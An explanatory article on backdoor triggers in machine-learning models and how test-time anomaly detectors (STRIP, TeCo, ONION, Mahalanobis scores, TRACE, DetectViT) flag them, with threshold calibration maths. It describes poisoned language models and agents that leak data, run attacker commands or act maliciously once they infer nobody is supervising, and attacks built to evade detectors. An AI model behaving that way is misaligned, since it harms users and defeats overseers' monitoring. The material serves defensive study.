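# Detecting backdoor triggers at test time as out-of-distribution anomalies, and the limits of their detectability

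## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does detecting it at test time involve?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model that makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger is present. In the classic example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a neural network to sort photographs of US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, but to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network gave that wrong label to 90.3% of the test stop signs with the square. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

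The yellow square is the trigger. Photographs that contain it are triggered inputs, and the rest are clean inputs. The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean photographs, compared with 90.0% for a network that the same researchers trained honestly. A customer who tested the backdoored network on clean photographs would probably have accepted it. Its accuracy on speed-limit signs was 82.9%, compared with 88.3% for the honest network, but the customer could not notice this difference without having the honest network too.

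Test-time detection means deciding, while the model is in use, whether the current input contains a trigger. One approach is to look for unusual inputs. Few stop signs have yellow squares on them, so a monitor built from normal photographs might flag one that does, even if its designers didn't know that yellow squares were a trigger.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers usually implant a backdoor by data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning attacks broadly as attacks during the training stage of a learning algorithm. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, pasted the trigger onto the copies, changed their labels and trained the network on the mixture. Training strengthened the link between the yellow square and the wrong label, as it did every other useful link in the data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*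 (2026) likens the result to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The backdoor is stored in the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so an inspector can't find it by looking for a malicious line of code.

The attacker can also be the model's supplier. Many users pay someone else to train a model or download a finished one, and the supplier controls the whole training procedure. Adapting the model to a new task afterwards may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained part of their network on Swedish signs, using only clean data, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, adds that an attacker with access to the weights can insert a backdoor without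 poisoned data, either by editing the weights directly or by building the backdoor into the model's architecture. Company insiders may already have that access.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents did not work. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The backdoor in this experiment only made the model produce gibberish, however, and in a companion experiment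 with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

More recent work has planted backdoors that cause harmful actions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text on which they first trained their models, then turned the models into command-line assistants using only clean data. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. A single attempt succeeds less often, but a deployed assistant handles many requests. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was only 10.5%. On requests without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on ordinary capability tests matched those of clean models. The poisoned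 text amounted to about 100 million tokens (word fragments), far more than the roughly 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed, though some attacks still succeeded when the poisoned share was 200 times smaller than 0.1%.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding assistants to run an attacker's code. All of these are researchers' demonstrations. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in real attacks, and their programme's detection methods found no coordinated attack among the publicly shared models they examined. This is somewhat reassuring, but a well-made backdoor is designed to evade such a search.

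### Where a defence can act

A defender can intervene before training, between training and use, or during use.

A defender can clean the data before training. NIST describes methods that remove suspicious samples on the premise that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones. Someone who downloads a finished model usually cannot do this, because they don't have access to the training data.

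In model-level detection, the defender examines the model itself after training. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ask whether someone with only the model's files can determine whether it contains a backdoor and, if so, recover the trigger. Reese and colleagues' programme concentrated on this stage because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and never see how they were trained. Detection is difficult at this stage because the defender has no triggered input and has to search for one, or for traces that the backdoor left in the weights.

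Test-time detection has an advantage because the attacker must show the model the trigger to activate the backdoor, which gives the defender a chance to examine it. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this point. The defender also has less to establish, since a test-time detector doesn't need to raise an alarm when a backdoored model processes a clean input. But the detector has to check every input quickly enough to stop the model's output from taking effect, and the first attack it misses may be the one that matters. Liu and colleagues see test-time detection as a last line of defence for people who can inspect neither the training data nor the model's internals, and as a complement to other methods for everyone else.

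The defender's access determines what information a detector can use. With black-box access, the defender can only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. An output may be only a label, such as "speed limit", or it may include a score for each possible label, which shows how close the decision was. With white-box access, the defender can also read the model's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. With either kind of access, the defender may also have a set of inputs known to be clean. Of the seven detectors that Liu and colleagues tabulate, five need clean data and three need white-box access.

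The defender normally lacks things that would make detection easier. A defender who knew the trigger could just search for it, for example by looking for a yellow square. With a few hundred triggered examples, the defender could train an ordinary classifier to separate them from clean ones. With a copy of the model without the backdoor, the defender could compare the two models and raise an alarm whenever they disagreed sharply. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know the trigger or what the backdoor makes the model do, and has no set of prompts that activate it. They regard methods that require such prompts as unrealistic in practice. That seems right for a model of doubtful origin, and it is why detectors that need only normal data are of interest.

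### Out-of-distribution detection

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlikely to have come from the distribution of normal data. In the simplest form of OOD detection, the defender fits a model of normal data to a collection of clean inputs, then uses it to give each new input an anomaly score. The less an input resembles the clean ones, the higher its score. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector flags the input.

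In another experiment, Gu and colleagues backdoored a network that recognises handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image, where they had checked that the clean images are always dark. Suppose a defender records the maximum brightness of each of the 784 pixels across a collection of clean images, then scores a new image by the largest amount by which any pixel exceeds its recorded maximum. A triggered image gets a very high score because its corner pixel is bright and the recorded maximum there is zero, so the defender doesn't need to know where the trigger is.

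In more general terms, let P0 be the probability distribution of clean inputs and Pb the distribution of triggered inputs. The defender can estimate P0 from clean samples and has no samples from Pb. A natural anomaly score for an input x is therefore −log P0(x), which is large when x is improbable under the clean distribution. For photographs or text nobody knows P0 exactly, so practical detectors replace it with something easier to compute, often a measure of distance between activations. (How particular detectors do this is the subject of the next section.)

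Using OOD detection to find backdoors assumes that triggers are rare in normal data. This is plausible because an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden must choose a trigger that seldom occurs in the customer's tests. If yellow squares were common on stop signs, for example, a network with a yellow-square backdoor would fail its acceptance test. The assumption still leaves two gaps.

A trigger as a whole must seldom occur in testing, but it need not look abnormal. An attacker can build an in-distribution trigger by combining ordinary elements in a rare way. Even a single familiar thing may serve. Reese and colleagues describe image backdoors that respond to a red car or to a person wearing glasses, with no alteration of the picture. Liu and colleagues note other triggers that change an image so slightly that people can hardly perceive them. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used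 each contained the name of a particular company, which makes them rare in general but ordinary on that company's own machines. A detector fitted to normal activity there would classify the trigger as normal. The clean distribution therefore has to be the one where the model is deployed, and an attacker may know that setting well.

The other gap is that most unusual inputs are harmless. Snow or graffiti on a sign is unusual, and so is a sign of a new design. In the digit example, a handwritten 7 with a tail that reaches the corner of the image would set off the alarm. An anomaly score measures how unusual an input is, not whether it activates a backdoor. For example, Gu and colleagues' network without a backdoor still classified 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square correctly, compared with 87.8% of those without the square. For that network, a photograph with the square is just slightly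 harder to classify. The same photograph is an attack only when it is given to the backdoored network, and a detector that looks at inputs alone cannot tell these situations apart.

### Measuring errors

A detector can therefore fail by flagging a clean input or missing a triggered one. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
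| Triggered inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that raise an alarm, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of triggered inputs that raise an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Neither rate means much without the other, since a detector that always raises an alarm has a detection rate of 100%. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but never raises either. The share of alarms that are false depends on both rates and on how common triggered inputs are.

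Because the rates depend on the threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. If three clean inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two triggered inputs score 3 and 5, the triggered input scores higher in five of the six possible clean-triggered pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it gives weight to thresholds with far more false alarms than any operator would tolerate, so a detector with a high AUROC may still be unusable.

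### When the model is an agent

So far the model has received one input and returned one output, but an agent acts repeatedly in an environment. The agent may be a program that plays a game, a robot, or a language model with access to tools. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) define an agent by its policy, a rule that maps each observation to a probability distribution over possible actions. For an agent that uses a web browser, an observation might be the contents of a page and an action might be a click. A run is one episode of acting and can be written as a sequence of observations and actions: (o1, a1), (o2, a2), ..., (oT, aT).

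Boisvert and colleagues formally describe a backdoored agent as one that follows its normal policy when the trigger is absent from the observation and a malicious policy when the trigger is present. Developers often train agents on recorded runs, which gives attackers another way to insert a backdoor. An attacker can supply poisoned recordings, or plant material on websites so that a trustworthy agent records bad behaviour while collecting the data. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 2% of the recordings, the resulting agent leaked confidential user information in more than 80% of the tasks in which the trigger appeared.

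Their trigger could be as simple as an invisible element on a web page, which, like the yellow square, is a pattern in a single observation. But an agent's behaviour can depend on what happens over time, so its trigger can also be an event or a sequence of events. A delivery robot's backdoor might activate after the robot has met a closed door, a wet floor and a person with a trolley, in that order. Each of these is routine, so a detector that scores observations one at a time would have no reason to flag any of them. A detector that scores the whole sequence needs a model of normal runs, which vary far more than normal observations do. It also has to detect the trigger before the harmful action, from an incomplete run.

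Some triggers have no fixed pattern in the observations. Reese and colleagues describe language models that behave helpfully when the prompt indicates that the year is 2023 and may insert security flaws into code when it indicates 2024. They also describe a demonstration agent that carries out its malicious action only after inferring that nobody is effectively supervising it. One clue it can use is how technically skilled the user seems from the wording of the request.

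## How do detectors recognise a triggered input to a classifier or language model?

Practical detectors use substitutes for the anomaly score −log P0(x). Some change the input and observe how the model's output changes. Others search the input for a part that doesn't fit, or compare the model's activations with those from clean inputs. The best-known examples date from 2019 to 2023, and many later detectors build on the same ideas. Each detector depends on some property of the trigger, and attackers have built triggers that lack it.

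### Changing the input and watching the output

An attacker usually wants a trigger that works on any image. Such a trigger will probably still work when the image is blended with another one, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) use this property to detect triggers in *STRIP*. Their detector blends the incoming image separately with randomly chosen clean images and runs the model on each mixture. In one of their examples, the backdoor makes a network classify any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. The network's predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with other digits, but were always 7 when the 8 had the square on it.

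To turn this into an anomaly score, STRIP uses entropy. If the model gives label i the probability pᵢ, the entropy of its prediction is −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A prediction split evenly between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, and one split 99% to 1% has about 0.08 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over all the mixtures and raises an alarm if the average is low. (Strictly, this measures how unsure the model is about each mixture, and not whether its answers differ between mixtures. Blending clean images usually produces both effects.)

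Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, using 100 mixtures per image. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of clean images. At that setting, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) or GTSRB (German traffic signs). On handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of the images with the square trigger. On the traffic signs, ten mixtures per image were enough, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

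These triggers all worked on any image and still worked after blending. Gao and colleagues built another backdoor whose trigger worked only on images of certain objects, such as aeroplanes and cats. It worked on 98.2% of those images but on fewer than 20% of images of ships and trucks. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such a backdoor unless the defender has triggered examples to study.

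Other triggers stop working when images are blended. For example, WaNet warps the whole image very slightly, and an "input-aware" attack computes a different trigger for each image. In tests by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR10, STRIP's AUROC was 0.79 for BadNets patches, 0.40 for WaNet and 0.28 for the input-aware attack. An AUROC below 0.5 means that triggered images tended to score as more normal than clean ones. A defender can't just reverse the rule, because the detector would then miss BadNets patches. *MISA* (2021) reports similar failures, in which blending stopped the backdoor from responding and the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

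Liu and colleagues' own detector, TeCo, corrupts the image instead of blending it, using 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at severities from 1 to 5. For each kind, it records the severity at which the model's label first changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The anomaly score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. With only four kinds of corruption, for example, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4 and 4, for a score of 0.5. A triggered image might give 1, 6, 6 and 2, for a score of about 2.3, because some kinds of corruption destroy the trigger at low severity and others leave it intact.

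Unlike STRIP, TeCo needs no clean images and uses only the model's final label, not its probabilities, but it may need 75 extra predictions for each image. Its AUROC averaged 0.943 across seven attacks, five datasets and four network architectures, and was about 0.92 on WaNet with CIFAR10. Its lowest AUROC was 0.68, on a small vision network attacked with BadNets patches, one of the simplest attacks.

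TeCo relies on triggers withstanding some kinds of image corruption much better than others. Liu and colleagues tried to remove that property by training backdoors to respond to corruption in the same way on clean and triggered images. With BadNets patches, this greatly weakened the attack. In one version, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.67, but the share of triggered images that activated the backdoor also fell, from 95% to 30%. SSBA, which hides a different invisible trigger in each image, lost much less. On CIFAR10, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59, while the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 92%. Liu and colleagues emphasise the trade-off between evasion and success, but it appears small in this case. The evasion was not reliable, since TeCo still had an AUROC of 0.91 against the same attack on two other datasets.

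The approach also works on text. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes a detector called RAP, which adds a specially constructed word to the input. This word sharply lowers the model's confidence in its answer on a clean sentence but hardly changes that confidence on a triggered one, because the trigger outweighs the added word.

### Searching for parts that do not fit

Early attacks on text classifiers inserted a rare word, such as "cf", at a random place in a sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, reasoned that such a word would be unlikely under an ordinary language model. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher the less predictable the text is to the model. ONION computes the perplexity of the whole sentence, p0, then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity of what remains, pᵢ. The suspicion score of word i is p0 − pᵢ.

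The ONION paper gives the example "I really love cf this 3D movie." With invented numbers, the perplexity might be 400 for the whole sentence, 90 without "cf" and 420 without "movie". Each word's score is the drop in perplexity when it is removed, so "cf" scores 310 and "movie" scores −20. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier. Although ONION is a filter, a defender can also use large changes in perplexity as an anomaly score for the whole sentence.

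Qi and colleagues tested ONION, which used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to protect two older kinds of text classifier. Across five attacks and three datasets, it lowered the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean text by about one point. In one experiment on 912 movie-review sentences with rare-word triggers, the attack succeeded on 18% of the 690 sentences from which ONION removed the trigger and on all 222 where the trigger remained. ONION also removed an average of 0.63 words from each clean sentence, mostly rare ones, with little effect on accuracy.

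ONION depends on the trigger being a small, clumsy insertion. A trigger sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" is fluent, and deleting one of its words leaves the rest in place. Against a fixed-sentence trigger in movie reviews, ONION only reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 76% for BERT, the stronger of the two classifiers. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that rephrases the input to fit a particular grammatical template. "I loved this film" might become "When I saw this film, I loved it." The trigger is the sentence structure, so there is no odd word to delete.

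The same problem probably affects newer language models. A perplexity test would easily find the rare symbols that Hu and colleagues tried as a trigger, but would probably miss the file paths, which were more effective triggers. File paths are common in requests to a command-line assistant, and many harmless paths contain unusual names.

Pasting or blending a pattern onto an image often leaves traces in its fine detail. FreqDetector checks for these traces in the image's spatial frequencies, which describe how rapidly brightness and colour vary across it. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR10, its AUROC was 0.99 for BadNets patches but only 0.57, on the same kind of network, for WaNet, which warps the image's existing content without adding a new pattern.

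### Measuring distance between activations

A trigger that looks normal in the pixels or words still has to change the model's decision, so it must change some of the activations that lead to that decision. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, looked for this change. They passed 1,000 clean inputs through the backdoored model and recorded the activations just before the final classification step. A new input gets a high anomaly score if its activations lie far from the clean ones, after adjusting for how the clean activations vary.

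Let z be the list of d activations for the new input, μ the average of the clean activations and S their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. The score is

s = (z − μ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (z − μ), where M = (1 − β)S + β(tr(S)/d)I.

Here I is the identity matrix, tr(S) is the sum of the activations' variances, and β is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the score would be the squared Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from a cloud of data, and at β = 1 it would be a constant multiple of ordinary squared distance. Xian and colleagues call this intermediate version the shrunk-covariance Mahalanobis score. If the clean activations followed a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance M, the score would be −2 log P0(z) plus a constant, so it would rank inputs exactly as −log P0 does.

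For example, a model might have only two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on clean inputs. Their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. With β = 0.5, the covariance in M shrinks to 0.4, and the score of an input with activations (a, b) is (a² + b² − 0.8ab)/0.84. An input with activations (2, 2) scores 5.7, and one with (2, −2) scores 13.3. In both inputs, each activation is two standard deviations from its mean, but the second input scores higher because one activation rose while the other fell, which rarely happens on clean inputs.

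With β = 0 the two scores would be 4.4 and 40, a much sharper contrast. The defender shrinks S anyway because it is hard to estimate. ResNet18, the image network in the main experiments, has 512 activations at this layer, so S has more than 130,000 different entries, and the defender must estimate these from 1,000 samples. Small errors in S can become large errors in its inverse. For another network, VGG19, Xian and colleagues used a layer with 4,096 activations. That is more than the number of samples, so S has no inverse without shrinkage.

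Xian and colleagues tested ten image attacks on CIFAR10 and GTSRB, with β = 0.5, and repeated each experiment ten times. They also gave a rule for choosing the threshold that bounds the false-positive rate. The table gives the AUROC for six of the attacks.

| Attack | STRIP, CIFAR10 | Xian and colleagues' score, CIFAR10 | STRIP, GTSRB | Xian and colleagues' score, GTSRB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
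| BadNets (patch) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blended (faint overlaid picture) | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| SIG (faint wave pattern) | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| TacT (works only on chosen classes) | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive Patch (built to resemble clean data in activation space) | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The improvement over STRIP is large. STRIP's failure on WaNet is well supported, since Liu and colleagues independently measured almost the same AUROC on CIFAR10. The two groups measured different AUROCs for STRIP on BadNets patches (1.00 and 0.79), so details such as the trigger and the network evidently matter. The new score was weakest on traffic signs, with 0.76 for SIG and 0.71 for TacT.

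The amount of shrinkage mattered in these weak cases. On GTSRB, raising β from 0.3 to 0.6 lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.71 for SIG and from 0.77 to 0.67 for TacT. Xian and colleagues write that changing β made little difference, which is mostly true on CIFAR10. On GTSRB, the way activations vary together seems to carry useful information, and shrinkage discards some of it. A defender without triggered examples cannot tune β to recover it.

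The score also worked on text, but its advantage was less consistent. In tests of BERT on movie reviews, it beat STRIP on two attacks, but two simpler measures of activation distance outperformed it on one of them.

The method assumes that triggered inputs produce activations away from those of clean inputs. An attacker who controls training can penalise that distance. LIRA penalises one measure of it, and Xian and colleagues built a second attack, M-attack, that penalises the Mahalanobis distance itself. On GTSRB, their detection score still reached an AUROC of 0.86 against LIRA and 0.82 against M-attack. Both attacks weakened the detector but did not defeat it, though a more determined attacker might do better.

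The activations may also look normal, with the backdoor lying in how the model maps them to an output. Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem with handwritten digits in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*. Their trigger made a network add one to the true digit. A detector based on three overall measures of activation size missed every triggered image. They then trained a small second classifier on clean activations and raised an alarm whenever its label differed from the network's. This reduced misses to 10%, with false alarms on about 3% of clean images.

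The second classifier was not always the better detector. For one CIFAR10 backdoor, which required a box and a circle to appear together, it missed 94% of triggered images, while the activation detector missed only 0.1%. Using both detectors covers more attacks than using either alone, but the combination still missed 79% of images when the trigger was a photographic filter applied to the whole traffic sign.

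### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC are perturbation detectors developed after STRIP. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, while IBD-PSC scales some of the model's parameters. *RPP* (2026) compares them on networks trained with equal and unequal numbers of images per class. With equal numbers, IBD-PSC detected 99.4% of BadNets images at a false-positive rate of 4.5%. In the most unequal setting, it detected 51.7% at a false-positive rate of 17.8%. SCALE-UP's detection rate fell from 100% to 67.3%, and its false-positive rate rose from 19.3% to 54.1%. Classes in real datasets often differ in size, so results on balanced benchmarks may be too optimistic.

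#### Object detection

An object detector, such as the one in a self-driving car, finds and labels many objects in a picture. A backdoor may make it report a person who isn't there or miss one who is. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method for detecting triggered inputs to these models. TRACE makes two kinds of change to the input and needs only the model's outputs and some publicly available pictures.

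TRACE first blends the input with various backgrounds at low opacity. The model's confidence in a real object usually fluctuates, because networks use the surroundings as a clue, but its confidence in an object created by a trigger stays nearly constant. To find triggers that make objects vanish, which leave no confidence to measure, TRACE also pastes a small stop sign at many positions. Networks recognise stop signs almost anywhere, so a sharp drop in confidence in the sign at one position suggests that a trigger is suppressing detections there. When the sign covers the trigger, missing objects may reappear. The anomaly score rises when detections are unusually stable across backgrounds or unusually unstable as the stop sign moves.

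Zhang and colleagues tested 42 backdoored models, covering seven attacks on six combinations of model and dataset. TRACE's average AUROC for these combinations ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, while STRIP's ranged from 0.53 to 0.57, hardly better than chance. TRACE did less well when the trigger was a pair of ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade TRACE. One that made objects vanish reduced the AUROC to 0.58 and still succeeded 75% of the time. As with TeCo, evading detection made the attack less reliable but still usable.

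#### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches. In each layer, several components called attention heads assign each patch a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next step. On a clean picture, different heads usually concentrate on different places. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a conspicuous trigger makes nearly all the heads concentrate on the same place, while a faint pattern spread over the picture affects them unevenly.

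DetectViT computes a score for each effect. One is the average similarity between the heads' weights, which is 1 if every head weights the patches identically and 0 if no two heads use any of the same patches. The other is the variance across heads in how widely each spreads its weight, measured by entropy. For each score, DetectViT takes the highest value across layers. It flags an image if either score is far above its average on 64 to 128 clean images, which may come from an unrelated dataset.

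On BadCLIP, an attack on a model that links pictures with text, DetectViT detected 100% of triggered pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.17%. TeCo detected 99.2% but also flagged 39.5% of clean pictures. On another attack, BadViT, TeCo detected 78.0% and flagged 61.9% of clean pictures, so its strong results from 2023 did not carry over. The evidence for DetectViT is narrower than these figures suggest. Three of its four test attacks used specially optimised patches, the fourth used a faint overlaid pattern, and none used warping or ordinary objects as triggers.

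#### Language models that accept pictures

Large language models write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so STRIP and TeCo have no label changes to track. Huang and colleagues and *BackdoorIDS* (2026) both address this problem for LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. The attack, BadVision, changes only the image encoder, which is enough to make the language model describe things that aren't in the image.

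BackdoorIDS hides more and more of the picture and tracks how its encoding changes. In the LLaVA test, it added 3.2 seconds to a 9.9-second response. More than half of the triggered pictures it missed did not activate the backdoor, so its miss rate somewhat overstates the danger. DetectViT adds almost no time because it uses attention weights that the model computes anyway. Both detectors protect the language model by checking the picture encoder, so they cannot detect a trigger in the user's text.

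#### Text prompts for image generators

Text triggers also affect text-to-image models. For these models, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) combines perturbation with activation distance. Its detector changes the strength of the connections through which the prompt influences the picture and records how the model's internal response shifts. It flags the prompt if the squared distance between this response and the centre of the responses to benign prompts exceeds a fixed threshold.

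*TokenScanner* (2026) includes a detector for both complete image generators and LoRAs, the small add-ons that people download to teach a generator a new style or object. Over 15 test settings, its AUROC averaged 0.993, with a detection rate of 95.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.65%. It takes about a millisecond per prompt. The detection rate was lower for some LoRAs that have a legitimate activation word, which the user types to switch on the new style. Such a word produces a strong learned response, as a trigger does, so the detector had more difficulty telling the two apart.

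## How is the alarm threshold set, and how many false alarms follow?

Without triggered examples, a defender cannot find the alarm threshold that best separates triggered inputs from clean ones, but can still control how often clean inputs raise an alarm. Defenders usually calibrate the detector by running it on a sample of clean inputs and setting the threshold near the top of the resulting scores.

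The obvious threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, the score that 5% of the clean sample exceeds, often gives a true rate above 5%. By chance, a sample may contain too few high-scoring clean inputs, which makes the threshold too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 clean cases. The true false-positive rate was below 5% for only about half of the thresholds.

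### Guaranteeing a false-positive rate

Xian and colleagues guard against this with a safety margin. Their method borrows from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turn almost any score into a decision with a known error rate. The defender picks α, the highest acceptable false-positive rate, and δ, the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Let n be the number of clean inputs and F̂(t) the share of them that score t or less. The threshold λ is the score at which

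F̂(λ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Without the square-root term, this would be the obvious choice described above. The term comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution of a random sample can differ from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two distributions differ by no more than this term at every score. In that case, at least a fraction 1 − α of all clean inputs score below λ, so the false-positive rate is at most α.

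The false alarm guarantee holds for any continuous score and any distribution of clean data, provided that the calibration inputs and future clean inputs are independent draws from that distribution. It does not cover the detection rate. A detector that raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would meet a 5% guarantee but catch only 5% of triggered inputs. Xian and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a detection rate without assuming something about the triggered inputs.

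Xian and colleagues use 1,000 clean inputs by default. With δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 40/2,000), or 0.043. To promise a false-positive rate of 5%, the defender must set the threshold so that only 7 of the 1,000 clean scores exceed it. The defender cannot promise a rate below 4.3%, because F̂(λ) would have to be greater than 1. For such rates, Xian and colleagues use the highest clean score as the threshold, and their theorem no longer applies.

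The margin is this wide because the inequality allows for the same error at every score, although sampling errors are much smaller near the top of the distribution than in the middle. If 1% of all clean inputs exceed some score, the share in a sample of 1,000 will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of that. Tong and colleagues avoid the inequality by calculating the risk exactly. They sort the n clean scores and use the k-th lowest as the threshold. The probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is then at most

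Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The defender takes the smallest k that brings this sum down to δ. If the threshold is the highest clean score, then k = n and the sum is just (1 − α)ⁿ. The defender therefore needs at least ln δ/ln(1 − α) clean inputs, which is 59 when α and δ are both 0.05. With 1,000 clean inputs, the lowest rate the defender can promise is 0.3%, not 4.3%. The fallback threshold that Xian and colleagues use is thus much better than their own theorem implies.

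These calculations assume that the detector scores calibration inputs and future clean inputs alike. Xian and colleagues use the same 1,000 inputs to fit their Mahalanobis score and to set the threshold. A fitted score tends to be lower on the data used to fit it, which would make the threshold too low. To avoid this, they choose the amount of shrinkage so that the scores of the fitting inputs and of other clean inputs show no difference in a statistical test. This seems to have worked, since the average false-positive rates in their image experiments stayed close to the chosen α. Keeping a separate set of clean inputs for calibration, as Tong and colleagues do, is safer.

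There is also a weaker conformal guarantee, which needs less data. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse it in detail. The detector gives each new input a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score)/(n + 1).

The detector raises an alarm if an input's p-value is at most α. A new clean input is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores (its own and those of the n calibration inputs), so the false-positive rate is at most α on average over all the calibration sets the defender might have collected. But the defender has only one such set. Guaranteeing an average rate of at most 1% takes 99 clean inputs, compared with 299 for the exact rule, which keeps the true rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence. With only 99, the true rate would exceed 1% for about 37% of defenders.

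Bates and colleagues also construct p-values that are valid, with probability 1 − δ, for every α at once, so an operator can adjust the threshold later. The drawback is fairly small. With 1,000 clean inputs and δ = 0.1, the lowest false-alarm rate these p-values can guarantee is about 0.46%, compared with 0.23% for the exact rule with α fixed in advance.

### False alarms over a run

An agent's run gives the detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step has a false-positive rate p and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in T steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. For p = 1% and T = 500, this is 99%, so nearly every clean run would set off the alarm. To keep this probability at 3% per run, the defender needs p = 1 − 0.97^(1/500), which is about 0.00006, or one false alarm in about 16,400 steps.

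The table gives the number of clean samples needed to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 3% per run, for runs of 500 steps. The defender can calibrate on whole runs, or on single steps with a stricter rate of 0.00006 per step.

| Guarantee | Single steps | Whole runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Xian and colleagues' rule, 95% confidence | about 500 million | about 2,050 |
| Tong and colleagues' exact rule, 95% confidence | about 49,000 | 99 |
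| Average-case conformal guarantee | about 16,400 | 33 |

These figures are again averages, and the false alarm rate a defender actually gets depends heavily on which examples happen to be in the calibration set. One defender in twenty would have a set so unrepresentative that more than about 9% of clean runs raised an alarm.

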